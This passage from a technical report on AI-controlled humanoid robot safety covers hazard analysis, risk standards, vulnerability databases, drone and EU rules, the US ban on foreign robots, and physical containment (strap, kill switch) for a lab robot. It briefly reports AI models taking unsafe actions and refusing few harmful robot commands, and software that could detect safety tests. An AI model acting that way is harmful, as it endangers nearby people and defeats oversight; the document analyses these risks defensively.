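A strap could serve the same purpose for the example machine as the float switch does for the tank. If the laboratory locks one end of a 3 m strap to an anchor 5 m from the door, a robot that falls over at the other end reaches 3 + 1.32 = 4.32 m from the anchor. The corridor is then outside B(c, T) for every component, including any that the inventory missed. The strap has to be strong enough to hold the robot, and the robot must be unable to open the lock. Students may also trip over the strap.

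### Tracing the blocked corridor with STPA-Sec

CCE concentrates on sabotage, but ordinary commands can also block a corridor. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control that can happen even when every part works. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) extended STPA to attacks as STPA-Sec. The analysis is the same until the last step, where the analyst also looks for deliberate causes.

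The analyst starts with a loss and the hazard that leads to it. Here the loss is that someone is hurt because they can't get out, and the hazard is that the robot obstructs the corridor when people need to leave. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains that negating the hazard gives a safety constraint, which in this case is that the robot must not obstruct the corridor when people need to leave.

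Next, the analyst draws a diagram of what controls what. A student gives the AI model a task, the model sends commands to the motion computer, and the motion computer drives the motors. The diagram also includes the stop button, the update service and the feedback each controller relies on.

The third step is to find unsafe control actions. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines these as commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. It lists four situations to check, which form the columns of this table:

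| Command | Missing | Given when it causes harm | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | The robot stays in the corridor after the alarm | The robot walks into the corridor during the evacuation | The robot starts to leave only when people reach it | The robot stops halfway through the doorway |
| Stop | The robot keeps walking towards the exit | The robot stops in the doorway | The robot stops only after leaving the room | The stop ends before everyone is out |
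| Cut the power | An intruder keeps control of the motors | The robot falls across the corridor | The power goes before the robot has sat down | The power returns during the evacuation |

The second column of harms shows that a stop function can block the corridor even when it works as designed. A 1.32 m tall robot that falls across a 1.5 m wide corridor leaves a gap of 18 cm. Most adults could step over the robot, but a wheelchair user couldn't get past and people might trip in smoke. If 60 people normally leave at one per second and the robot halves that rate, the last person gets out a minute later.

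The last step is to ask why each of these could happen. STPA distinguishes between a controller issuing an unsafe command and a machine failing to carry out a safe one.

| Part | How it could leave the robot in the corridor | Type of cause |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | It takes "everyone out" as an instruction to the robot | Unsafe command |
| Motion computer | An attacker walks the robot out and keeps it there | Unsafe command |
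| Stop button | A student presses it while the robot is in the doorway | Unsafe command |
| Update service | New software ignores the command to return | Command not carried out |
| Wi-Fi | The router loses power, so the command to return never arrives | Command not carried out |
| Knee motor controller | It fails and the robot falls | Command not carried out |
| Battery | It runs out in the corridor | Command not carried out |

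The strap deals with all seven, but locking the door doesn't. People must be able to open an escape door from the inside without a key, and a robot may also be able to push open a door that a frightened student can.

In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a prototype robot with two arms that hold patients in position for breast X-rays. Staff can't do this themselves because of the radiation. The team combined STPA with a second method, in which analysts consider whether each of the robot's services could be missing, unrequested, early, late or wrong. Many of the hazards they found came from bad timing, actions that started too soon and people misreading what the robot was doing, rather than from broken parts. The study took place during design, so it shows what these methods can find but not how often those hazards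 would occur.

### Why likelihood still matters

Almost every strong machine is unacceptable if judged by its worst case. Cars, forklifts and cooking robots can all kill people. A laboratory that refused any equipment with a possible death in H(c, T) would have to give up the robot, the ladders and probably the solvents. Worst-case planning also has no obvious stopping point, because there is always another unlikely way for someone to die, and guarding against it takes money away from preventing common injuries.

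Dale Peterson (2021), who writes about the security of industrial control systems, likes much of CCE but rejects the premise that a capable attacker always gets in. If that were true, he argues, buying anything that merely makes an attack harder would be pointless, yet CCE allows such measures in its final phase. He would treat the likelihood as small but not zero and spend each dollar where it reduces risk the most. Once some basic security is in place, he thinks that often means reducing the consequences, so he would recommend many of the same measures as CCE.

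Peterson estimates that a CCE project takes a visiting team and the organisation's own staff six to twelve months. No university laboratory would spend that long on one robot. He also offers a two-step version, in which the organisation identifies the worst events that a cyberattack could cause, then finds a way to make each one less harmful.

An example with assumed figures shows how the two approaches can lead to different purchases. Suppose the robot's knee has a 5% chance per year of injuring a hand, at a cost of $20,000. The expected loss is $1,000 a year, and a guard that prevents 80% of these injuries saves $800. The blocked corridor has a one in 100,000 chance per year and would cost $10 million, so the expected loss is $100 a year. Even if the strap eliminated that loss, the guard would save eight times as much.

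If the true chance of a blocked corridor is one in 1,000, its expected loss is $10,000 a year and the strap is worth far more than the guard. The laboratory can estimate hand injuries fairly well from experience, but it has almost no evidence about which figure is right for the attack. Most of the disagreement between the two approaches comes from this lack of evidence.

### ISO 12100 and IEC 62443

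ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery safety, takes likelihood into account. The designer defines how people will use the machine, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, then identifies the hazards and estimates the risk of each. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its probability, which depends on how often and how long people are exposed to the hazard, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether people can avoid or limit the harm.

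The hazard of a hand caught behind the example machine's knee rates badly on the last of these, because nobody can pull free of a force of 1,200 N. Exposure is low if students put their hands there only during repairs, and the laboratory can lower it further by removing the battery first.

ISO 12100 then requires designers to reduce risk in a fixed order. They first try to remove the hazard through the design, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on warnings and instructions. In practice this brings the standard closer to CCE than its use of probability suggests, because both put removing a harm ahead of making it rarer.

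IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, avoids having to put a number on the chance of an attack. It asks what kind of attacker the system should withstand:

| Security level | What the system should withstand | Example in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | A student connects to the wrong robot |
| 2 | A deliberate attack with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation | A prankster uses a published tool |
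| 3 | A sophisticated attack with moderate resources, specialised skills and moderate motivation | A criminal who knows Unitree's software |
| 4 | A sophisticated attack with extensive resources, specialised skills and high motivation | A foreign intelligence service |

The owner divides the equipment into zones with similar security needs, chooses a target security level for each zone, and compares it with the level the equipment achieves. The levels describe attackers, not the harm an attack could cause, so a temperature sensor and a humanoid robot can have the same level. The owner considers consequences only when choosing the target.

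The levels also depend on skill being scarce. If an AI agent can find in hours what used to take a specialist days, someone with general skills can carry out an attack that once belonged at level 3. The laboratory may then need a higher target even though its robot has not changed.

### Scores for flaws, robots and agents

Engineers who have to fix many security flaws usually rank them by a severity score. The CVE list, the standard public catalogue of these flaws, doesn't provide one. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* points out that CVE entries contain no information about risk, impact or fixes.

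Most severity scores for security flaws come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how easily an attacker can use a flaw with the resulting loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Suppose a flaw gives anyone in Bluetooth range full control of a device, with no login and no action by the owner. Under version 3.1, ease of attack contributes 2.84 and impact 5.87, and CVSS rounds the total of 8.71 up to 8.8, whether the device is a talking toy or a 35 kg humanoid. Version 4.0 lets users record a danger to people, but not in the base score, which is what databases usually publish.

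Alias Robotics, a robot security company, developed the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System to correct this. Its scores also reflect safety and a flaw's effects on other systems that depend on the robot, so the humanoid can rank above the toy. But they can't account for everything that matters in a particular room. The same flaw is far less dangerous in a robot hanging from a gantry than in one walking through a crowd.

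Other scores compare whole robots. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, compared 39 known attacks with 35 defences and weighted the results by risk. The three humanoids they assessed, SoftBank's Pepper, Unitree's G1 EDU and Agility's Digit, scored between 39.9% and 79.5% for security maturity. A buyer could use these scores to choose between robots, but they measure how well a robot resists attack, not what it could do after a successful one.

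The ARC framework scores AI agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including blast radius. Liu and colleagues give illustrative scores for seven types of agent. Physical agents, such as self-driving cars and surgical robots, get a 3 for blast radius, autonomy, authority to act and irreversibility, but their average across all twelve dimensions is 1.92, compared with 2.08 for software agents that use outside tools. Ranking agents by their averages would therefore place a surgical robot as less risky than a program that queries other companies' databases.

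ARC avoids this result because a single score of 3 is enough to put a system in the top tier. This worst-case reasoning has the usual drawback of rating many systems as high risk. Four of the seven types end up in the top tier, including systems that only advise a doctor or a banker, and none is in the lowest tier.

The tiers also barely reflect containment. If the strap lowers the robot's blast radius from 3 to 1, the average falls from 1.92 to 1.75. The tier stays the same because the robot can still do irreversible harm, so a laboratory that looked only at the tier would have no reason to buy the strap.

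The scores are uncertain. ARC's rubric gives a 3 for full authority to carry out transactions, yet its example agent that makes payments gets a 1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that a score can become outdated as the agent changes.

### Injuries, hijackings and known flaws

Records of ordinary robot accidents go back decades. Larry Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, identified 41 robot-related deaths in American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. Most involved stationary robots, and many happened during maintenance. Nathan Sanders and colleagues searched US federal reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022 and found 77 robot accidents with 93 injuries, including amputated fingers and broken bones.

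These figures are a good reason to cut the power before repairing a robot. They are much weaker evidence about humanoids, which were almost absent from workplaces in those years. They are also counts rather than rates, because nobody recorded how many hours the robots worked. The records were not designed to show whether an attacker had tampered with the robot.

Waymo can calculate a crash rate because it knows how far its cars have driven. It compared its injury crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles with those of human drivers and found 82% fewer. Although this is Waymo's own analysis, the distance makes it strong evidence about crashes in normal service.

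Even a perfect driving record over 270 million miles would not rule out an attack on many cars at once. If an event never happens in n miles, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n per mile, which for 270 million miles is one event per 90 million miles. But this calculation assumes a constant rate, and a hijacker who got into the company's systems might affect many cars on the same day.

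In May 2024, attackers took control of Ecovacs robot vacuums in homes in several American cities. Australia's ABC News reported that attackers used one to shout racist abuse at a family in Minnesota and another to chase a dog around a home in Los Angeles. These were attacks on owners, not researchers' demonstrations, so the likelihood of a malicious takeover is above zero. The attackers apparently gained nothing except the owners' distress. A vacuum can do little more than frighten people and spy on them, so the case is poor evidence of what the same attackers would do with a stronger machine.

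Surve and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that there had been no major publicly documented cyberattack on humanoid robots. Their claim doesn't cover other kinds of robot, attacks that victims kept quiet about, or injuries, so it doesn't show that no hijacked robot has ever injured anyone. People who favor weighing likelihood can take it as a sign that such attacks are rare. Their opponents can reply that attackers have had few humanoids to target.

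The Robotic Hacking Community's database is evidence of the opportunities attackers have. Of its 255 robot flaws, 81 could have serious physical effects and about half have a confirmed fix. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that an attacker could use 167 of the 255 (65%) over a network, without logging in or needing the user to do anything. The group stresses that it judged the physical effects itself rather than observing them in attacks.

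The article doesn't give the number that would be most useful, which is how many of the 81 dangerous flaws have no fix. The published totals are consistent with any number from 0 to 81. The database also counts flaws in products that researchers chose to examine, so it can't show what share of all robots is vulnerable.

The group isn't entirely independent of the security industry. VicOne, which sells security products, helped build the database, and according to CTFtime, researchers from its LAB R7 organise the related Robotic Hacking Village. This doesn't discredit the counts, but someone without a commercial interest should redo the severity judgements.

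### Matching the method to the decision

The laboratory can use both approaches. Worst-case planning works best where a cheap physical measure eliminates an outcome, or where one mistake could affect many machines. Planning for the likely case is more useful where failures are common enough to count.

| Decision | Better starting point | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Where the robot can walk and what is within its reach | Worst case | Straps and locked cupboards are cheap and work against an attacker |
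| Whether many robots should share a key | Worst case | One theft could compromise them all |
| Which AI model to use | Likelihood | Tests give failure rates, and any of the models could send the same harmful command |
| How often to inspect the joints and hands | Likelihood | Wear is frequent and fairly predictable |
| Which flaw to fix first | Both | A flaw that could injure someone is urgent, especially if attackers already use it |

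Some severe outcomes are hard to prevent. A robot that walks among students can fall on one of them, and the laboratory can prevent that only by keeping the robot away from students or not letting it walk. If the laboratory does neither, it is accepting some chance that the robot will fall on a student, and it should try to estimate that chance.

Better records would make those estimates more reliable. Makers could publish their robots' working hours along with injuries and near misses. Investigators could check a robot's logs for tampering after every serious injury and record what they find, even if it is inconclusive. Databases of flaws could note which ones attackers have used against real owners. Two independent teams could also rate the severity of the same flaws to show how closely such ratings agree.

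Even good records would take time to accumulate. To be 95% confident that hijacked robots kill someone less than once in 10,000 robot-years, analysts would need about 30,000 robot-years without such a death. A fleet of 10,000 robots would reach that total in three years, but the result would apply only to the attackers, tools and software of those three years.

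## Restricting use by what a machine can do or by who made it

Governments can't tie every robot to an anchor as a laboratory can, so they impose deployment restrictions, which are conditions on where, near whom, with what tools or on what network a machine may operate. Some depend on what the machine can do, as indicated by properties such as its weight or speed, and others on who made it or in which country it was made.

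Supporters of restricting by capability argue that a 35 kg robot falling on a student releases up to 227 J whether it was made in Hangzhou or Boston. Inspectors can measure a robot's mass, speed and reach, but its maker's loyalties are hard to measure and can change if the company is sold. A capability rule also gives every maker a reason to build lighter and slower machines, because those face fewer conditions.

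### A drone over a suburb

Drone regulators have worked this idea out in the most detail. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of national aviation authorities, publishes a method called Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). Version 2.5, from 2024, begins with a ground-risk class that depends on the drone's size, its top speed and the number of people below. These are the classes for smaller drones:

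| People per km² | Up to 1 m across and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area closed to outsiders | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fewer than 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fewer than 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Fewer than 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Fewer than 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Fewer than 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Each step up means a crash would be expected to hit roughly ten times as many people. From the second row of figures down, each row has ten times the population density of the row above, and each column covers about ten times the crash area of the column before.

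Suppose a company wants to inspect roofs with a drone that is 2 m across and flies at up to 30 m/s, over a suburb with 3,000 people per km². The ground-risk class is 6. A parachute that cuts the expected harm by 90% lowers the class by one, and good evidence that most people below will be indoors lowers it by one more, to 4.

SORA then combines this number with the risk of hitting another aircraft, rated a to d, to give an assurance level from I to VI. This level determines how much proof the company needs that the drone, the crew and the procedures are reliable. If the air risk is b, the inspection flight is at level V without the safeguards and level III with them. The European Union requires a certificate for the drone's design at level V, much as it does for a crewed aircraft, but not at level III. If the company flew the same drone over a field closed to outsiders, the ground-risk class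 would be 1 and the assurance level II.

The method also considers where the drone could go if the crew lost control of it. The company has to look at the population within the distance the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 km. At 30 m/s, this distance is 5.4 km. The area is a reachable set with T = 180 seconds, and the more people live inside it, the stronger the evidence has to be that the drone will stay in its planned area. In the same three minutes, the example humanoid could get 360 m from its starting point, so its reachable set would include the whole building and the street outside.

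### Work areas without people

For humanoids, the closest equivalent to the closed field is a fenced area that nobody enters while the robot is on. Factories have kept robot arms in such areas for decades. Opening the gate trips a switch that stops the robot, and nobody can restart the robot from inside the fence.

A humanoid needs a better gate, because stopping it safely takes time. If the robot needs three seconds to sit down (an assumed figure), a student who opens the gate and walks in at 1.6 m/s will be 4.8 m inside by then. The gate should stay locked until the robot has sat down and its power is off. The student can then take the key inside, so that nobody else can start the robot by mistake. The fence also has to withstand a falling robot, and the latch has to be out of the robot's reach.

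The drawback of fencing off humanoids is that companies buy them to work in places built for people. Inside a fence, an arm bolted to the floor can often do the same job with no risk of falling over. Instead of using a fence, a laboratory can run the robot in the same space after the students have gone home.

### Waymo and the California freeways

In November 2026, California restricted where Waymo's driverless cars could operate. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the state barred them from freeways on 11 November, after several cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept carrying passengers on city streets.

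The physics supports treating freeways separately. A car at 65 mph has almost seven times the kinetic energy of the same car at 25 mph, and workers behind a row of cones have little other protection. But California acted because of how the cars had behaved; their weight and speed were the same as the week before. Although regulators can use capability to judge where a mistake would be worst, they need a record of behaviour to decide whether mistakes are too frequent. They will need a new record if Waymo changes its software and asks to return.

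### Two EU laws on tampering

A speed limit is of little use if an intruder can change it. Two EU laws deal with this risk, and both apply to every maker that sells in the EU, wherever it is based.

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is due to apply from 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazard. Makers must identify the software and data that keep the machine safe and protect them against accidental and deliberate corruption. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause a hazard. The machine must also record changes to this software and its settings, and keep a log of new versions of safety software for five years after installation. Such a record might have shown that someone had replaced the file of safety limits on the Universal Robots arms that IOActive attacked, if the attacker couldn't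 erase the record.

The regulation comes close to requiring a limit on blast radius for machines that learn. Their control systems must not make them act beyond their defined task and movement space. The maker therefore has to define that space, and Unitree's request for a "sufficient safe distance" does not define it.

The regulation covers only machines put on the market after it starts to apply, so a G1 bought in 2025 falls outside it. It also exempts machines built specially for research and for temporary use in a laboratory, but that probably doesn't include a robot on general sale, like the G1 EDU.

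The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most products that connect to a network. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. From 11 December 2027, when the rest of the law applies, makers will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws, with secure default settings, and with protection against unauthorised changes to commands, programs and configuration. They must also keep a software bill of materials and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. A company that ignores reports of flaws, as Hypershell did, will then be breaking EU law if it still sells there.

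For most products, however, makers assess their own compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act. An EU buyer in 2028 will therefore rely largely on the maker's word, although the maker will risk a fine for a false claim.

### Whoever signs the updates

The argument for restricting robots by maker is that the maker can change a robot after it passes inspection. An engineer can spend a month on a robot, find nothing wrong and approve it. A few days later, the maker can send a signed update that raises the speed limit, turns on the microphones or disables the stop. The robot installs the update because the signature is valid. The inspection was correct, but it applies only to the robot as it was before the update.

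A maker can pose a risk without being malicious. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, so the government could order a Chinese company to do something it would rather not do. Other governments can also put pressure on their companies, as critics of this argument point out, but that doesn't help an American utility that is worried about China.

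The other part of the case is scale, which a capability rule for single machines can miss. A 5 kW home solar inverter is harmless by any such rule. If one company can switch off 600,000 of them at once, the grid loses 3 GW, which is the largest sudden loss the continental European grid is designed to withstand. The danger comes from the number of machines that the maker can control with one key, H_fleet(k, T).

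The argument is much weaker for a single robot, because a laboratory that relies on physical limits has already accounted for the possibility that the robot's maker is hostile, except in what the robot records and transmits.

### The American ban on foreign-made robots

The United States adopted an origin rule on 28 July 2026. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) maintains the Covered List of equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Equipment on the list cannot receive the FCC authorisation that most electronic devices need before anyone may import, market or sell them in the country. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) added both kinds of product to the list, one day after a group of agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC a determination on each.

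The robot determination gives two reasons. It calls dependence on foreign robots a supply chain vulnerability that could disrupt the economy and national security, and warns that hostile actors could spy on Americans through the robots' data or "remotely commandeer the robots." The inverter determination says that foreign firms could switch inverters off or use them to collect data. An inverter's ordinary internet connection would be enough for this, so the concern doesn't depend on the reports of undocumented radios in inverters.

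*FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, describes the evidence in the robot determination, which cites the flaw that exposed thousands of home robots in early 2026, the Bluetooth takeover of Unitree robots in September 2025, and the remote-access service in Unitree's robot dog. Outside researchers found all three. These findings are good evidence that the robots were insecure, but none shows a maker or a government taking over a customer's machine.

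An "advanced robotic device" is a machine that moves on the ground, works at a distance from its operator, and weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any dock. It must also have a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its navigation, perception, data collection, or remote operation. The weights of an AI model count as software.

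A robot is "foreign-produced" if it doesn't qualify as a domestic product under federal purchasing rules. According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, a domestic product must be manufactured in the United States, and domestic parts must make up more than 65% of the cost of its components, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. The company's nationality makes no difference. Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* notes that the purchasing rules waive the domestic-parts requirement for off-the-shelf goods, which would leave only the U.S. manufacturing requirement.

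| Machine | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| New model of humanoid or robot dog made abroad | Yes |
| New model of robot vacuum or lawnmower made abroad, over 2 kg | Yes, if it meets the rest of the definition |
| Driverless warehouse vehicle that follows a fixed path | Possibly |
| Robot arm bolted to a factory floor | No |
| Surgical robot | No |
| Self-driving car | No, the Commerce Department has separate rules |
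| Robot model that the FCC authorised before 28 July 2026 | No, shops may keep selling it |
| Robot that someone already owns | No |

A fact sheet from the FCC (2026) adds that the ban doesn't affect sales to the federal government or use by it.

The Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) can exempt a robot by granting a conditional approval. According to Morrison Foerster, applicants must disclose their owners, list every component and commit money to a plan, with set dates, for moving production to the United States. Applications for robots that depend heavily on Chinese suppliers are very unlikely to succeed. Approval therefore depends on industrial policy as well as security, and even a perfectly secure robot could be refused if its maker has no plan to manufacture in the United States. Applications close on 1 January 2028.

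Under the FCC's ordinary rules, the listing would have blocked even security fixes for robots already on the market. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows software and firmware updates that protect consumers to continue until at least 1 January 2029. This is sensible, because anyone in Bluetooth range can attack an unpatched G1. But it also leaves every Unitree robot already in the country connected to the maker's update service, which is the main reason for restricting by maker.

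The rules have changed several times since July. Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) explains that on 20 August the FCC limited the inverter entry to models that work in parallel with the grid, exempted those that qualify for an American manufacturing tax credit, and confirmed that wired connections count. The FCC also said that driverless warehouse vehicles may fall under the robot entry. Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* reports that the FCC approved the first robots on 9 September, four lawnmowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna.

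The law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* reports that in October the FCC for the first time let a company change the hardware of a robot authorised before the ban. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* identifies the company as Intel, which uses the robots in its factories. In the same week, the FCC barred two products because they contained chips made by HiSilicon, a subsidiary of Huawei. That restriction applies to parts from companies on the Covered List, wherever the finished product comes from.

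### Drones and connected cars

The robot ban follows the pattern of a drone ban from 22 December 2025. The FCC (2025) said in a fact sheet that people could keep flying drones they already owned and that shops could keep selling approved models. Within two weeks it exempted drones on a Pentagon list of cleared models and drones that met the domestic product test, and it later exempted toy drones. The law firm Pillsbury notes a separate proposal to stop the import of "military-grade" foreign drones that the FCC had already approved, so existing approval may not protect a model forever.

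The Commerce Department's January 2025 rule on connected vehicles fits the argument about updates much better, because the department looks at who controls the company and its software, while the FCC looks mainly at where the factory is. The rule bars cars with certain communication or self-driving software linked to China or Russia starting with model year 2027, and certain communication hardware starting with model year 2030. It also restricts makers under Chinese or Russian control, even if they build their cars in the United States.

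This difference leaves a gap in the robot ban. A Chinese company could assemble a mass-market robot in Ohio, pass the domestic product test and keep its signing key in China. An American company that assembles its robots in Taiwan falls under the ban even if it keeps the key in California. The FCC's choice is a poor way to decide who can change a robot's software, though it makes sense as a way to protect the supply of robots, which was half of the determination's reasoning.

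### What each kind of rule misses

Restricting machines by maker changes how likely someone is to misuse a machine but not what the machine could do, so a domestic humanoid has the same H(c, T) as a foreign one with the same mass, motors and network access.

It may not lower the likelihood much either, because flaws are common in American companies' products. The Vision 60 robot dog let people on its internal Wi-Fi steer it without logging in, and anyone with one stolen certificate could have commanded hundreds of thousands of Shark vacuums. A trusted company can also lose control of its updates. In 2020, attackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a Texas software company. SolarWinds signed the update itself, and about 18,000 customers installed it.

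The ban could even keep some robots less safe. K&L Gates note that makers can't change the hardware of an authorised robot without a separate waiver. Unitree would probably need a waiver to add an independent safety controller to the G1s it sells in the United States, while the current version, which has no documented safety controller, can stay on sale.

Capability rules fail in a different way, because they depend on the declared limits being true. The G1's published speed of 2 m/s, for example, is not its maximum. If the inspection drone could fly at 40 m/s with a software limit removed, it would move into the next column of the SORA table, and its ground-risk class would be 7 instead of 6.

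A maker can also deceive the inspector. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. A robot's software could detect a safety test just as easily. Inspectors can guard against this by measuring what the motors and battery can physically deliver, regardless of the software settings, although this will make many machines look more dangerous than they are in normal use.

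Thresholds can be badly chosen too. The FCC's definition, which is partly a capability rule, treats a 3 kg vacuum and a 35 kg humanoid alike but leaves out robot arms that are bolted in place, the type of robot involved in most of the recorded deaths. Its threshold of 200 kilobits per second is 80 times the average rate at which the G1 sent data to its main server during the audit. A connection just below that threshold could carry three telephone conversations, and a motor command needs far less capacity.

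| Problem | Capability rule | Maker or origin rule |
|---|---|---|
| A heavy robot falls on someone | Helps | No effect if a similar robot replaces it |
| The maker sends a harmful update | Helps if the limit is physical | Helps if the rule follows control of the signing key |
| A criminal steals the signing key | Helps if the limit is physical | Little effect |
| One company can switch off many small devices | Helps only if the rule counts the whole fleet | Helps |
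| The maker lies about a limit | Fails unless someone measures it | Helps if the excluded makers are the ones that lie |
| The machine is already in use | Can apply at once | The FCC ban doesn't apply |

A better rule would combine the two. Regulators could set physical conditions for every machine based on what it can do, and require independent control of updates once a single key can update more than a certain number of machines or megawatts. For the largest fleets, they could also require a second organisation to countersign each update. This would protect against both a hostile maker and someone who stole the key, as long as the second organisation examined each update before signing it.

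### Objections from makers and researchers

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the drone market, is suing over its place on the Covered List. Tom's Hardware reports, citing an April court filing by DJI, that the FCC revoked authorisations for 14 existing products and blocked 25 launches planned for 2026. Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States have fallen by 60% to 70%. DJI's main complaint is procedural, that US agencies never carried out the security review of its products that Congress had given them a year to do, even though DJI publicly asked them to begin.

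This is a fair objection to a finding that a particular product is insecure. It is less persuasive against the argument about updates, because a clean review in 2025 would not show whether the software of 2027 is secure. DJI could answer that argument only by giving up sole control of its updates.

Unitree faces a second restriction. ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reports that the Pentagon put the company on a list of firms it says have ties to the Chinese military or aid it, a claim Beijing "firmly opposes." IMPO's *Security Risks Used to Reinforce Foreign Robotics Block* accepts that the security risk deserves action but reports that some people consider the FCC's ban closer to "market protectionism."

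The market figures make the suspicion understandable. About 15,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025. Unitree and its Chinese competitor AGIBOT each shipped more than 5,000, while Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred at most. A Morningstar analyst told the Associated Press that the ban protects American developers from price competition but won't materially slow China's progress. A policy can both protect an industry and improve security, but security alone doesn't easily explain the requirement for a plan to build in the United States.

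American researchers could lose their cheapest test robots. MIT and Carnegie Mellon work with the G1, and Nvidia based a reference design for humanoids on a Unitree body. Laboratories can still buy the models the FCC authorised earlier, but not their successors. According to K&L Gates, the FCC also lets up to 4,000 foreign-made robots enter the country for research and development without authorisation, and has proposed cutting that limit to 40.

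This could harm security as well as robotics. The public knows about the Go1's remote-access service and the Bluetooth flaws because researchers obtained the robots and examined them. With fewer new models in American laboratories, researchers there will find fewer flaws in robots that people elsewhere still use. An exception for isolated test laboratories would add little risk, since a robot in a shielded room can't send data out.

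### Conditions of use for the example machine

If the example laboratory is in the United States, it can keep its G1 EDU and continue to update it. The ban doesn't tell the laboratory where the robot may walk or what it may hold. The earlier findings do:

| | Earlier finding | Condition of use | Does it hold against a hijacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone | On a 3 m strap, the robot can fall as far as 4.32 m from its anchor | Lock the strap to an anchor 5 m from the door. Nobody crosses a line 4.5 m from the anchor while the battery is connected | Yes, if people obey the line |
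| Speed | Above 0.41 m/s, walking into a chest exceeds the ISO limit | Set a software limit of 0.4 m/s | No |
| Tools | Blades and hot liquids injure people with almost no force from the robot | Allow only light plastic objects inside the line, and no blades, heat, glass or solvents | Yes, if people keep the area clear |
| Surroundings | AI models carried drinks over power strips and pressed a key on a computer | Keep power strips, keyboards and touchscreens outside the line | Yes, if people keep the area clear |
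| Network | The robot streams sound and images unencrypted on its local network | Connect one cable to one offline laptop, and unplug the microphones | Yes, while the laptop stays offline |
| Radios removed | Two Bluetooth flaws gave intruders root access | Install the latest firmware, then take out the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth module | Yes |
| Supervision | AI models refused few harmful instructions when controlling a robot | A trained student holds a wired stop whenever the battery is connected | Yes, if the student reacts |
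| Stop test | Unitree documents no separate safety controller | Fit a switch in the battery cable and test it every week with the robot on the gantry | Yes |

The conditions support each other. Cutting the power makes the robot fall, but when nobody is within 4.5 m of the anchor, the fall can damage only the robot and the floor, so the laboratory can use a simple switch that no software can override. The network cable and the switch's wire can run along the strap. The laboratory has to fit and test the switch before it removes the radios.

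The speed limit is the only condition that fails completely against a hijacker, and the zone doesn't rely on it. The limit is still worth having because someone will eventually step over the line by mistake, and being hit at 0.4 m/s is much better than being hit at 2 m/s.

These conditions make the robot less convenient. It can still fetch the cup if the cup is plastic and the bench is within reach of the strap, but it has to put the cup down inside the line. A student collects the cup after the robot has sat down and lost power. A laboratory that studies how people and robots hand things to each other couldn't work under these conditions. It would need either a lighter robot or a documented safety controller and measured contact forces before letting anyone closer.

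### Changes that require a fresh analysis

The conditions apply to one robot with one set of software and tools in one room. EU law recognises the same problem. Under the Machinery Regulation, someone who modifies a machine in a way that the maker didn't foresee, and creates a hazard that calls for new protection, takes on the maker's legal duties for the modification. The laboratory can use a lower threshold and repeat part of the analysis after any of these changes:

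| Change | What may no longer be true | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Which services run, what the software limits are and how the robot stops | The port scan, traffic recording, speed measurement and stop test |
| AI model | How often it chooses a harmful action, and which programs and files it can use | The task tests and the check of its permissions |
| Tool | Reach, sharpness, weight and stored heat | The zone and contact calculations, and the list of permitted objects |
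| Site | Distances, exits, floor, neighbours and networks | Everything except the teardown |

Replacing the AI model requires the least work, because the zone already accounts for any command the robot can carry out. The laboratory doesn't have to measure the strap again. If it had relied on the old model's good behavior to let people stand next to the robot, it would have to do much more.

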